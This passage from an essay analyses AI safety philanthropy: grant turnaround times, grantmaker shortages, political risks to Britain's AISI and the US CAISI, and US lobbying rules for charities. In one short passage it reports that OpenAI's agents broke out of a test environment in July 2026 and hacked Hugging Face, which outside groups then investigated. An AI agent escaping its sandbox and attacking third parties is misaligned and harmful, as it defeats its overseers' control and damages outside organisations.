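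Lightcone Commons tries to shorten this wait by holding a round every three months. Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, set August 22 as the first deadline and October 22 as the date for recommendations, with money to follow within about a month, though the donors promise only to pay within two months. Lightcone Commons has since published the results of that round. An applicant who missed the August deadline by a day has to wait five months, until about January 22. If applications arrive evenly through the year, the average wait for a decision is three and a half months, compared with two in the schedule.

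For projects that cannot wait, Manifund donors can give trusted individuals a budget to spend on their own judgment. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors and has one full-time employee, also focuses on urgent gaps. These small funds are probably the fastest source of private money, but they provide only a small part of it. Manifund gave about $6 million in 2025, roughly what Coefficient gave every five or six days.

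### Fast Grants

Most of these quick funds were influenced by Fast Grants, a program for COVID-19 research that the economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, a founder of the payments company Stripe, started in April 2020. Cowen and Collison had found leading virologists waiting to hear whether they could use even their existing grants to study the new virus.

The program launched about ten days after its founders had the idea. The application form took under 30 minutes to complete, and the founders promised a decision within 48 hours and money a few days later. Only scientists who ran their own labs and already worked on COVID-19 could apply. The founders expected a few hundred applications and received 4,000 in the first week.

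Twenty reviewers, most of them early in their careers, read more than 6,000 applications over the life of the program. At least three reviewed each application that won funding, while a successful NIH application typically goes through 10 to 20 scientists and officials. The reviewers did not have to agree, because the program sought projects that one or two people thought well worth funding. Grantees had to post their papers openly and send a one-paragraph update each month, and they could freely redirect the money within COVID-19 research.

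Fast Grants met its 48-hour deadline in the first round. Later rounds took up to two weeks, often because reviewers wanted to check earlier results. In 2020 it raised more than $50 million and made over 260 grants, with overhead below 3 percent.

The founders then surveyed the recipients. Of those who answered, 32 percent said that the grant had sped up their work by a few months, and 64 percent said that the work would not have happened without it. The second figure is probably too high, because recipients have reason to speak well of the grant and cannot know what another funder would have done a few months later. a16z also says that most of the recipients might have found the money eventually, and that the founders' best judgment is that the program brought some important work forward by perhaps six months.

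Six months is a lot in a pandemic, but speeding up work by six months is a much smaller claim than 64 percent of the work existing only because of Fast Grants. In terms of the five-year project above, the founders believe that their money mostly removed the delay rather than making the whole project possible.

Fast money did not help much when something other than funding caused the delay. Fast Grants paid for several trials of existing drugs, but very few took place, typically because university ethics boards and similar bodies were slow to approve them. Its founders also acknowledge that the program did not affect when vaccines arrived. Its clearer successes needed fewer permissions. One was a saliva test developed at Yale, whose own School of Public Health had not provided money in time. Another was a group of sequencing labs that helped the United States increase its tracking of new variants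 about sixfold.

The donors to Fast Grants were mostly individuals, some of whom gave more than $1 million without ever speaking to the founders. Relatively few organizations contributed, which the founders attributed to the project seeming odd. So the project's speed is better evidence about rich people acting on their own than about foundations.

### What a delay costs when the subject is moving

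Delays matter more in AI safety than in most sciences because the systems under study change so quickly. One measure of this change is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the evaluation group METR, reports that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months.

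At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon grows by a factor of 2 to the power *d*/3.6 during a wait of *d* months. It grows by a factor of about 1.3 in six weeks and about 5.7 in nine months. The Alignment Project took 23 weeks from deadline to announcement, which corresponds to a factor of about 2.8.

Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, measured by how long the tasks take people. On the same trend, the figure would have been just under five hours nine months earlier. If a researcher had applied for a grant then to study how AI agents fail at an afternoon's work, and had waited nine months for the money, the study would start when agents could do more than three working days' work.

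This does not make the grant 5.7 times less valuable, because a time horizon measures neither how dangerous a model is nor how much anyone can learn from it. The trend also may not hold outside software. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check. A later start also gives the researcher a more relevant model to study and better AI tools for studying it.

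What a delay costs depends mainly on how long the work stays useful. A test of one particular model loses most of its value once the company replaces that model, while a good mathematical result may last for decades. Suppose that a project would be equally useful in every month until some fixed date, after which it is worth nothing. Each month of waiting then takes a month off its useful life:

| Useful life if the work started today | Value lost to a six-week wait | Value lost to a nine-month wait |
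|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 15% | 100% |
| 2 years | 6% | 38% |
| 5 years | 2% | 15% |

Fast donors are most valuable in the top row, where a slow funder's money arrives after the work has stopped mattering. In the bottom row, speed is a modest advantage, and choosing a better project could easily matter more. Much of what donors fund, such as training new researchers, is closer to the bottom row. But someone who thinks the dangerous period will come and go within a couple of years would place nearly all projects near the top, which is one reason donors who expect advanced AI soon care so much about turnaround times.

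### Quick governments and slow foundations

Governments can also be quick. In April 2023 Britain announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models. It named the investor Ian Hogarth as chair in June, and by November it had turned the taskforce into a working institute with its own staff, the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). No private donor in the field had built anything comparable in that time. The institute attributes its pace to a special structure that lets it "operate like a startup" inside government.

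Humanity AI also took seven months from its launch to announce its first grants. Ten foundations set up this pooled fund in October 2025 and promised $500 million over five years for work on AI in the public interest, which is much broader than safety. They announced the first $18.1 million, less than 4 percent of the total, on May 12, 2026. In *Humanity AI's First $18M*, Griffin (2026) found no sign of an open competition for the 12 grants of $500,000 in that first batch, so a long contest among applicants does not explain the wait. Ten foundations need time to agree with each other, whether or not their money is private.

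Operation Warp Speed, the US government's pandemic vaccine program, is a public example on a far larger scale. a16z calls it bold and successful, even in an essay in which it mostly criticizes public funders for being slow.

The British taskforce and Warp Speed both had the attention of a head of government. A prime minister who wants something can shorten the noticing and deciding stages to weeks, and can overrule departments that would slow the building. But few problems get that attention, and it tends not to last. The ordinary grant program for the same subject seems, from public information, to have missed its announced decision dates, and its second round has not appeared. Donors should therefore expect to be faster than the state on routine work and on subjects ministers have not noticed, but not on subjects a government has made a priority. They can lose that advantage if they decide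 slowly by committee.

### Too few people to give the money away

According to grantmakers, lack of staff now slows private AI safety funding more than lack of money does. In March 2026, a former Coefficient grantmaker estimated with low confidence that only 30 to 60 people in the world worked full-time on investigating and recommending AI safety grants.

If so, and if the six largest private funders give what they are expected to in 2026, each grantmaker will be responsible for about $29 million to $58 million, up from $9 million to $18 million in 2025 with the same number of people. Coefficient told applicants for its 2026 vacancies that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. It also told them that when it hires one person fewer, the money that person would have moved usually sits in an account for another year.

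That claim comes from a recruitment notice, and recruiters have every reason to make a job sound important. Coefficient's actions are better evidence. It closed its open call for AI governance proposals to give staff more time to create new organizations, though it would have preferred to do both. It also extended the deadline for its vacancies because too few people had applied. The former grantmaker says that while he was there, proposals that looked worth funding sometimes sat in the queue or were rejected because nobody had time to assess them properly.

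A good objection to this is that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires temporary evaluators, who look at applicants for a month or two and recommend millions of dollars in grants. Either the fund is making poor grants this way, or Coefficient could do the same and clear its queue. One of those evaluators made this argument to Coefficient and named five well-known organizations that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million.

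Coefficient gave general reasons why a group that performs well can still have room for more money, but did not discuss individual organizations. Some groups are trying to depend less on Coefficient. Others have grown since their last grant, and Coefficient's staff cannot reassess every group every few months. More importantly, the new employees would spend much of their time finding a gap, designing a project to fill it and persuading a suitable founder to start it, which takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications.

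This defense is reasonable, but it only explains why Coefficient lacks time for the simpler grants. Those grants don't have to wait, because other funders with lighter methods can make them. A donor who wants speed may therefore do more by paying for another grantmaker, or by giving a budget to someone who already knows the field, than by giving to the funder with the longest queue.

The shortage of grantmakers can also make private funding slow. If donations triple and the number of grantmakers stays the same, funders have to make larger grants, check each one less or take longer. Larger grants favor organizations that are already big, and checking less makes funders more likely to support weak projects.

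### The price of haste

The Alignment Project's slower process gave applicants time to improve their proposals. The project received over 800 applications from 42 countries and shortlisted 101 after a first check for relevance, feasibility and the team's ability. Shortlisted applicants then worked with AISI staff on their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board chose the final 60, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The schedule set aside four weeks for this joint work, almost half of the planned time.

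Fast Grants skipped that stage and accepted more failures. According to InfluenceWatch, a conservative site that tracks donors, several scientists doubted that such hasty review could produce well-designed studies. The founders say that more time would not have changed many decisions, but they had made those decisions easier by limiting applications to established scientists already working on the virus. A large share of the grants went to people at the top 20 universities, although the reviewers did not formally score an applicant's institution. AI safety has fewer established researchers, and many of its applicants want to start new organizations.

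Lightcone Commons loosens the rules further. It does not require evaluators to assess every application fully or attend meetings, and it lets them stick to subjects they know. The organizers warn that applicants have an incentive to oversell and that rich donors often fall for confidence tricks. As a safeguard, donors can see the evaluators' reasoning and move money away from those with poor judgment. This works over several rounds, but it cannot recover money lost to a bad grant in the first round.

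Whether a funder should decide quickly depends on how much extra vetting improves its choices and how soon the work stops being useful. Suppose a quick funder takes six weeks to decide and 60 of every 100 projects it supports turn out useful, while a careful funder takes nine months and 80 of every 100 do. If the work is useful until two years after the application, the quick funder gets the value of about 57 useful projects funded without delay, and the careful one gets 50. If it is useful until five years after, the quick funder gets 59 and the careful one gets 68. The two are equal at about 32 months.

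These numbers are invented, and they leave out the harm that some failed grants do, for example when a project publishes a dangerous method or discredits a sound idea with lawmakers. When a grant could do such harm, careful review is worth more than the calculation suggests. A donor should take longer to review a grant for research on biological weapons than one for rented computing power, even if both are equally urgent.

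Funders can often act quickly and still evaluate carefully. On Lightcone Commons, an individual grantor can send a project $10,000 immediately. If the next full round awards the project money, the first $10,000 of the award goes back into the grantor's budget and the project receives the rest. This puts only a small sum at risk on the quick decision, lets the team start work, and gives the evaluators some results before they decide on the larger amount.

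## Tolerance for political risk

A funder that moves fast will sometimes back the wrong project in public. Private donors should find this easier to live with than officials do, since nobody can vote them out. But political risk covers three separate hazards, and private money is much safer from some than from others:

- Embarrassment: a grant fails, or merely sounds odd, and somebody has to defend it.
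- A change of priorities: a new government, minister or budget has no room for the work.
- Retaliation: a government or a company punishes a funder or grantee for something it did or said.

### Who bears each risk

Ministers tend to have to answer for embarrassing decisions at public funders, even decisions they had no part in. ARIA, the British funder of high-risk science, chooses its own projects, but the AI minister still had to explain when its chair, Matt Clifford, took a lobbying job at Anthropic and planned to keep his ARIA post. The House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) is a letter to the minister from Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee. She called the arrangement a clear conflict of interest, asked what checks the government had made, and gave him two weeks to send a reply, which she said she intended to publish. A foundation could ignore a letter like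 this.

Ministers also gain little from a predecessor's program, even if it succeeds, so a change of government can end work that nobody has judged a failure.

Civil servants seldom face such questions in public. But a bold grant that works does little for their careers, while one that fails can hurt them. When priorities change, they usually move to another post and the project loses its money. They have more to fear from retaliation, because the people they might annoy control their jobs.

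A foundation can tolerate embarrassment as long as its donor can. Its priorities do not depend on elections, but one or two people can change them without consulting anyone. Retaliation is a bigger worry than embarrassment, because a foundation could lose assets and its tax exemption, and its founders often have businesses and reputations to protect.

Small charities have the least protection. If most of a charity's income comes from one funder, any of the three hazards could close it. A donor may readily accept a risk that would ruin its grantee. Suppose that answering a legal demand costs $200,000, a fifth of the annual budget of a $1 million charity. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving is on track to give $2 billion to all causes in 2026, and $200,000 is only 0.01 percent of that.

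### The American center

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025, soon after President Trump took office. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center kept testing models, and that fall it published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

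CAISI's leadership became much less stable in 2026. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, resigned in July after three months. His resignation alone is weak evidence of political pressure, because a Commerce Department official described the appointment as interim from the start, according to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. Commerce officials expected to name a successor within weeks, but more than three months later they had not, and the head of NIST was still running both CAISI and NIST.

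The evidence of closer White House control comes from an Associated Press report that ABC News carried on November 8. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the center's leaders to report informally to one of its offices. Both insisted on anonymity to avoid repercussions for current staff. Critics of the arrangement fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings that the tech industry dislikes. The report gives no example of this happening, and some people quoted in it said that being closer to Trump could bring the center more attention and money.

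The center has also become less open. By August, members of Congress were asking why it had suddenly stopped releasing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems. It still publishes other work, such as the November 24 draft guidance on measuring uplift, but guidance on running tests is much less awkward for a company than the results of a test on its model.

All this happened while the administration was taking more interest in testing. On June 2 Trump ordered the government to evaluate models' hacking abilities before release, with developers giving agencies up to 30 days of early access, according to Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026). The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reports that in October his AI task force told developers they must report security incidents. The government is still involved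 in testing, but it has weakened the independence of the center that does it, and the public now learns less from the tests. A donor who watched only the center's budget would miss these changes.

### The British institute

When Peter Kyle changed AISI's name in February 2025, the government also narrowed its scope. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, and it added a criminal misuse team run jointly with the Home Office. A researcher who studies discrimination by AI systems could fairly call this a political retreat, but the program kept the parts most important to a donor mainly worried about biological weapons or loss of control.

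AISI's more serious trouble came from Washington. In June 2026, White House officials signaled that there was "zero chance" of exempting Britain from restrictions on Anthropic's most advanced models, according to *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (Koopman, 2026). A second dispute followed in September. *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (Koopman, 2026) reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let the US government test new models before AISI saw them. A senior official said that the companies were American and that the government wanted to make sure their systems were secure before allies received them.

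Anthropic did not give AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, saying that access was initially limited to US organizations. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, confirmed that AISI had not received the model but said it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. The request therefore had uneven effects. On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had already reversed it.

AISI had no legal way to resist, because it cannot compel a company to share a model. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report, lists this among the gaps in British law. A new law might help less than it seems, because if the British government demanded a model and the US government told the company to wait, the company would probably obey whichever government had more power over it.

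Private funding would not have solved this problem either, because Anthropic limited access to Mythos 5.1 by country. A British charity would have been shut out along with AISI, though an American one might have kept its access.

### Has Britain lost interest?

Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, claimed before August 2026 that political support for AISI had weakened under the British government at the time and that ministers could quickly dismantle what had taken years to build. It offered no evidence, and it had a reason to stress the danger because it was explaining why it had given $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank.

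The grant pays for polling and press work in defense of Britain's AI safety institutions. If a year of AISI's work is worth the roughly $89 million it costs, the grant only has to lower the chance of losing that year by just over 0.1 percentage points to break even. Nobody can measure a change that small, though, and the low threshold doesn't mean that polling meets it.

Events since then have mostly gone against the claim. In October the Treasury promised AISI another £120 million, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to dismantle it. AISI has also outlasted Rishi Sunak's Conservative government, which created it. In November 2026 the Labour prime minister, Andy Burnham, credited Sunak with founding the institute and called it a "global asset".

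Burnham was speaking to a committee of MPs on November 30, the day after AISI's directors sent him a letter about the pace of AI development. He read out two passages, which *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces. In the first, the directors wrote that AI companies now use AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this speeds up development. They said it was highly uncertain how far this would go, and whether AI could eventually build better AI without any human involvement (recursive self-improvement).

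In the second passage of Byrne's transcript, they concluded that, if nothing changes, AI may improve faster than people's ability to supervise and control it, and that serious harm could follow. They said they were highly uncertain about this too.

The Prime Minister's Office published the four-page letter that afternoon (AI Security Institute, 2026), and the signatories also posted it on the institute's site as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Officials had put an alarming and uncertain judgment in writing, and the government released it within a day. This is strong evidence that a state institute can speak plainly, though the American center's reports are unpublished.

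This was an easy case for the government, however, because the letter supported what Burnham wanted to say. He had said in September that AI would be at the top of Britain's agenda when it takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of major economies. He used the letter to introduce four principles: human control of AI, openness about its risks, independent checks on developers, and using AI for good. A letter that criticised British policy, or one that arrived while ministers were courting an AI company, would be a harder test.

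AISI looks politically secure in Britain but vulnerable abroad, because the British government has less power over American developers than the US government does. CAISI is less secure at home, where politicians have kept changing its name, its leaders and what it publishes.

### What private donors avoid

Private donors avoid some subjects too. Coefficient Giving says it sometimes finds outstanding projects that Good Ventures, its main source of money, chooses not to support. It gives the example of conservative groups that could do influential work on AI policy. The limits on what Good Ventures will support have changed over time, and Coefficient has not given a full list of them.

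Part of the reason may be that Good Ventures' money would make such groups less effective. Coefficient argues that groups on the right benefit from donors who are recognizably on the right, and that groups working on European policy benefit from European donors. Dustin Moskovitz has been one of the largest donors to Democratic campaigns, so a conservative think tank that took his money would have to explain it to its allies. In that case, declining the grant is sensible, but it leaves a gap in funding for conservative groups, which are among those a Republican administration is most likely to listen to.

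In 2024 Good Ventures also stopped funding a handful of areas that had made up less than 5 percent of the grants it funded through Open Philanthropy. Moskovitz explained that controversial grants use up a donor's time, energy and reputation as well as money. Ministers face a similar problem, but other donors can step in for Good Ventures, and Coefficient actively looks for people to do so.

Donor-advised funds add another cautious party, the sponsor, which legally controls the money and has to approve each gift. *Wall Street's Nonprofits Use Selective, Opaque Logic to Defund Charities* (Simani, 2026) found that several large sponsors with ties to Wall Street firms cut off charities with little or no explanation. Some sponsors made the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, ineligible for gifts after the Justice Department charged it with fraud. A former general counsel of Vanguard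 Charitable, a large sponsor, told Simani that sponsors do this to protect their own brands.

About a quarter of individual giving in the United States goes through donor-advised funds. If prosecutors charged an AI safety charity, the funds' sponsors could stop sending it grants long before a trial, even if donors wanted to keep giving and the government hadn't asked the sponsors to do anything.

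### Attacks on funders and their grantees

Critics often attack AI safety groups over their funding. In *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (2026) told readers of the conservative Washington Examiner that Anthropic's allies back organizations warning about AI. The headline implies that such groups only pretend to be independent. Some donors do have stakes in AI companies, so it is fair to raise the subject, but a group's funding does not show whether its warnings are wrong.

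Coefficient attracts similar suspicion. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, has had to say that it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", according to TNW. Its founders and early staff were sympathetic to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. TNW says this sympathy put Coefficient years ahead on AI safety but also made it a target. Berger now thinks the movement's name has "a lot of baggage".

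Criticism in the press does a foundation little harm. Pressure from the tax authorities is a greater threat, and it has been getting closer to AI. *China 'throwing gasoline on the fire' in AI data centers race* (Nomani and Mizell, 2026) reported that in September 2026 two House Republicans, Jason Smith and John Moolenaar, alleged that the Chinese Communist Party was using tax-exempt groups to stir up opposition to AI data centers, and urged the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to investigate. Opposing data centers is a different cause from AI safety, but both can mean slowing AI companies down, so a hostile politician may treat them as the same.

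Some AI safety money also comes from foreign donors, such as Jaan Tallinn, who is Estonian, and Macroscopic Ventures, which is Swiss. In July the House Ways and Means Committee took up bills that would make tax-exempt groups disclose foreign funding (Cohn, 2026, *House Republicans target tax-exempt groups with latest bills*). Disclosure would give critics a convenient list of grantees, though many people would consider the requirement reasonable.

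The most serious reports concern plans to revoke tax exemptions. In August the New York Post reported that Treasury officials were drawing up a "blueprint" for doing this to left-leaning groups, including the Open Society Foundations, and wanted to finish much of the work before the midterm elections. In a letter that the Senate Finance Committee (2026) posted on September 2, senators demanded to see the plan. They pointed out that federal law forbids senior executive branch officials from asking the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer, with a penalty of up to five years in prison. Earlier in the year, the head of the IRS testified that the agency had "never" acted on the president's remarks about his opponents.

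None of the organizations the senators named works on AI safety, and the reports describe a plan to revoke tax exemptions, not an actual revocation. But the threat can still change behavior. A charity that loses its exemption may owe tax on its income, its donors can no longer deduct their gifts, and foundations face extra paperwork to keep supporting it. A cautious board might drop a controversial grant to avoid a small chance of these consequences, and people outside the organization would not know.

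Companies can apply pressure as well. In 2025, while fighting a lawsuit from Elon Musk over its plan to restructure, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits, several of which had criticized the plan. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a small advocacy group, said a sheriff's deputy came to his home one evening with a subpoena that covered his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI replied that Encode had supported Musk in court and that it wanted to know who was funding the group. Encode denied that Musk was funding it.

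Companies are entitled to use subpoenas in a lawsuit, and a hidden backer would have been relevant to OpenAI's case. But even a group with nothing to hide has to pay a lawyer and search its files when it is subpoenaed. Private grantees are more exposed to this than a state institute. OpenAI could hardly have subpoenaed AISI's staff at home over their criticism, though it could have stopped sharing models with them.

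The claim that private donors tolerate more political risk than governments do holds for embarrassment, but only partly for changing priorities. It is least convincing for retaliation, because a rich foundation can pay for a long fight but the charities it funds often can't.

### When private money insures against a state retreat

One reason to keep private funding alongside a state program is that if one stops, the other can carry on. This protection is weaker if both tend to stop at the same time. Suppose that each year the state has a 20 percent chance of dropping a line of work and its private funder has a 10 percent chance. If the two events are independent, both happen in 2 percent of years. But if a hostile government also frightens donors, so that the private funder has a 50 percent chance of stopping in the years when the state does, the work loses both funders in 10 percent of years.

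Private funding protects best against political risk when officials have lost interest, or when they keep testing but stop telling the public the results. For example, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026, the month Fall resigned, and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, which investigated jointly. Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers worked on OpenAI's premises for six days.

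Redwood depends on philanthropy, and its latest grant from Coefficient was about $36.6 million, more than three times CAISSI's annual budget. Donors can therefore easily replace the American center's spending, but not its legal standing or its place inside government. Redwood and METR could investigate only because OpenAI gave them access.

Donors who want insurance against the state withdrawing also have to fund a backup team in advance, because a new team takes months to hire. Suppose a standing team costs $5 million a year and the state withdraws in one year out of five. If the team is useful only in that year, the donor spends $25 million for each year the team is needed. If the team also does work worth $2.5 million in each of the other four years, the net cost falls to $15 million. Donors should therefore prefer backup teams that do valuable work while the state is still active, such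 as publishing their own tests.

Privately and publicly funded work are likely to fail together in three situations. In the first, both need access that a company or a government can cut off, as with Mythos 5.1. In the second, a government turns against AI safety itself, closing its own program and using tax law or prosecutors against charities. In the third, AI share prices fall, which could shrink donors' wealth just as a government short of revenue cuts its budget.

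Donors can do something about the first two. Researchers don't need permission to study models that anyone can download, although those models usually trail the best closed ones. A reserve worth a year's spending, or a shared fund for legal costs, would let a small charity outlast an investigation. Donors can also fund teams in different countries, which are less likely to lose access or tax status at the same time. In September 2026 an American charity was probably a better backup for AISI than a second British institute would have been. An American charity that fears its own government may be safer with a partner in London.

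## Advocacy and lobbying

Advocacy can change a government's mind after it loses interest in AI safety work, while a privately funded backup team can only keep that work going. Advocacy is also the clearest case for private money, because governments will not pay outsiders to campaign against government policy, and the law often forbids them to pay for lobbying at all. A lobbying grant therefore rarely replaces public money, though it may replace another donor's.

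Officials can argue for policies of their own, as AISI's directors did in their November letter to Burnham. But they work for ministers, so they cannot campaign for a bill that ministers oppose.

### What each funder may pay for

Nonprofits and universities may not use US federal grants to try to influence elections, the passage of federal or state bills, or decisions to sign or veto them. The lobbying section of the grant rules in eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, also bars them from using grant money to urge the public to write to legislators, or to attend hearings or analyze bills in preparation for lobbying.

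The rule restricts the grant money rather than the organization. A charity with $1 million from a federal agency and $1 million from donors may lobby with some of the donors' money. Grantees may also publish nonpartisan research and, when a legislator makes a documented request, give factual evidence about their funded work. A publicly funded scientist can therefore tell a committee how well an AI test works, but can't use the grant to ask the committee to require it.

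The restriction may soon widen. In May 2026 the White House budget office proposed a rule that would stop grantees from using federal money for public messaging on policy positions unrelated to the grant, according to the American Council on Education's summary, *Office of Management and Budget Government-Wide Regulations for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026). The rule would also let agencies end grants at their own discretion, which might make grantees nervous about lobbying even with private money. Congress has blocked the rule only through December 11, 2026, according to AIBS's *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*.

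American law limits private payers too, by very different amounts:

| Payer | Lobbying legislators | Supporting candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Federal grant | No | No |
| Private foundation | Only indirectly, through general support or project grants to charities | No |
| Public charity, or 501(c)(3) | Yes, up to a limit | No |
| Social welfare group, or 501(c)(4) | Yes, without limit | Yes, if this is not its main purpose |
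| Individual | Yes | Yes, with caps on gifts to candidates |

A private foundation may not earmark a grant for lobbying, but it may give general support to a charity that lobbies. In an example from the IRS's *General support grants to public charities*, a charity tells a foundation that it lobbies a state legislature on mental health. The foundation owes no tax on its grant, even if the charity later spends the money on that lobbying. A grant is earmarked if there is an oral or written agreement to use it for lobbying, according to an IRS information letter (IRS, 2004), which is nonbinding general guidance.

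Foundations may also fund a particular project that includes some lobbying. The IRS's *Specific project grants* limits each foundation's grant to the part of the project's budget that isn't lobbying. If a project costs $1 million, including $200,000 for lobbying, each foundation can give at most $800,000. But the 2004 letter says that a foundation need not consider the project's other funders, so two foundations could give $500,000 each and cover the whole budget.

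These rules define lobbying as attempts to influence a legislature, but not attempts to persuade an agency to change a regulation. Foundations can therefore fund much of what people call advocacy, including reports on AI risk, briefings that take no view on any bill, and campaigns to make the Commerce Department's testing guidance stricter.

### How much a charity may lobby

By default, lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of a public charity's work. The IRS has never set a threshold for "substantial", so charities that rely on this test face some uncertainty, according to Political Law Briefing (2026). Most can avoid the problem by choosing a spending limit under section 501(h) of the tax code instead. Using the rates in IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, a charity that spends $2 million a year on its charitable work gets this allowance:

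| Part of annual spending | Share it may spend on lobbying | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Second $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Third $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Last $500,000 | 5% | $25,000 |
| **Total: $2 million** | **12.5%** | **$250,000** |

The charity may spend no more than a quarter of the allowance, or $62,500, on grassroots lobbying, which means asking the public to press legislators about a bill. Under the statute that Counsel Stack reproduces, it owes a 25 percent tax on anything over either limit. If it spent $100,000 on public appeals and $50,000 on meetings with legislators, it would be within its total allowance but would still owe $9,375, because it spent $37,500 too much on the appeals. A charity that lobbies excessively over four years can lose its tax exemption.

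The allowance is capped at $1 million, which a charity reaches when it spends $17 million a year. Ten independent charities that spend $2 million each can spend a combined $2.5 million on lobbying, while a single charity that spends $20 million can spend only $1 million on it. A donor who wants charities to lobby therefore has a reason to support several small ones.

501(c)(4) groups have no limit on how much they can lobby, but donors cannot deduct gifts to them. Foundations can support a 501(c)(4) group's other work if they monitor how it uses the money, a duty the IRS calls expenditure responsibility. They must also make all reasonable efforts to keep their money out of lobbying, which is usually why donors support such a group.

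Donors who give to a 501(c)(4) group instead of a charity lose the tax deduction, which can be expensive. Under the federal rules that began in 2026, a donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a charity gets no tax benefit on the first $25,000 and saves 35 percent of the rest, or $341,250. The gift therefore costs the donor $658,750. At the same cost, the donor could give a 501(c)(4) group only $658,750, so the group has to do about 1.5 times as much good per dollar to be the better choice. State taxes and gifts of shares change the figure.

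Britain has similar principles but no formula like 501(h). The government's standard grant conditions prohibit using the money for paid lobbying. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, allows them to campaign for a change in the law if this serves their charitable purpose. They may not support a political party, and political activity may not become their only purpose. British trustees therefore have more room for judgment than American ones but less certainty about where the limit is.

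### The argument for moving money from research

A grant normally pays for one team, while a law can change what every developer does and how much the government spends. The House bill on CAISSI, for example, would double the center's $10 million a year for six years, adding $60 million in total. Assuming a federal dollar does as much good as a donor's dollar, $1 million of lobbying for the bill would break even if it raised the chance of that money arriving by 1.7 percentage points. An increase of 0.2 points would be enough for the $100 million a year in the amendment that Obernolte withdrew.

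As with the polling in defense of AISI, a low threshold does not show that a campaign meets it.

Advocates add that safety research has little effect if companies ignore its results. One developer may adopt a costly safeguard voluntarily, but its competitors can gain by skipping it unless a law requires all of them to adopt it.

Supporters of funding advocacy also argue that it is short of money. A former employee of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington lobbying group that closed in 2025, estimated that direct advocacy received about $20 million of the $800 million a year that went to AI safety, or 2.5 percent. The true share could be from 1 to 15 percent, because funders do not publish every grant and may be especially likely to leave out political ones. *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025) also concludes that policy and advocacy are much more neglected than technical research.

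Some versions of this claim exaggerate the gap. One critic searched Coefficient's list of 158 AI grants for 2025 for the word "policy" and found only three grants for policy work. A reader named several more of over $1 million each, including grants to the Center for a New American Security and the governance research group GovAI. But these are research organizations and think tanks, so the point about lobbying mostly stands. A count of 501(c)(4) groups would also miss some charities that campaign, such as PauseAI US.

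Few institutions can fill the gap, because many donor-advised funds and corporate matching programs do not give to 501(c)(4) groups, and neither do most foundations. In 2025, the public grant lists of the main AI safety funders showed that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported several such groups. Coefficient had recommended at least one large grant, $3 million to Americans for Responsible Innovation in August 2024. Founders Pledge excluded these groups from its recommendations. Individuals can fund them more easily with their own money, if they are willing to forgo the tax deduction.

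Coefficient Giving wrote in October 2025 that progress in AI had increased the political appetite for advocacy and led to many promising new projects. If good groups are now easier to find, the old ratio of research to advocacy funding is less likely to be right. But research may receive more money partly because it costs more. It needs computing power and highly paid engineers, while a small lobbying team mostly needs salaries and an office near the legislature.

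### Why the Center for AI Policy closed

The dispute became personal when the Center for AI Policy ran out of money. It had wanted Congress to require licenses and independent audits for advanced AI models, strengthen legal liability, and give the government emergency powers. Because that plan was ambitious, the center also drafted smaller bills on cybersecurity and whistleblowers.

Over two years, the group's staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff and ran eight briefings, which reached over 150 people. Three congressional offices accepted edits that the group thought made their draft bills meaningfully safer. The group endorsed about a dozen bills, and three sponsors quoted it in their press releases.

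Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, blamed the funders. He counted about three researchers for every advocate in American AI governance, and about four academic-style thinkers for every political advocate on the funders' staffs. He argued that grantmakers with research backgrounds find research easier to appreciate. He also found almost no one at five major funders who had made grants outside effective altruism.

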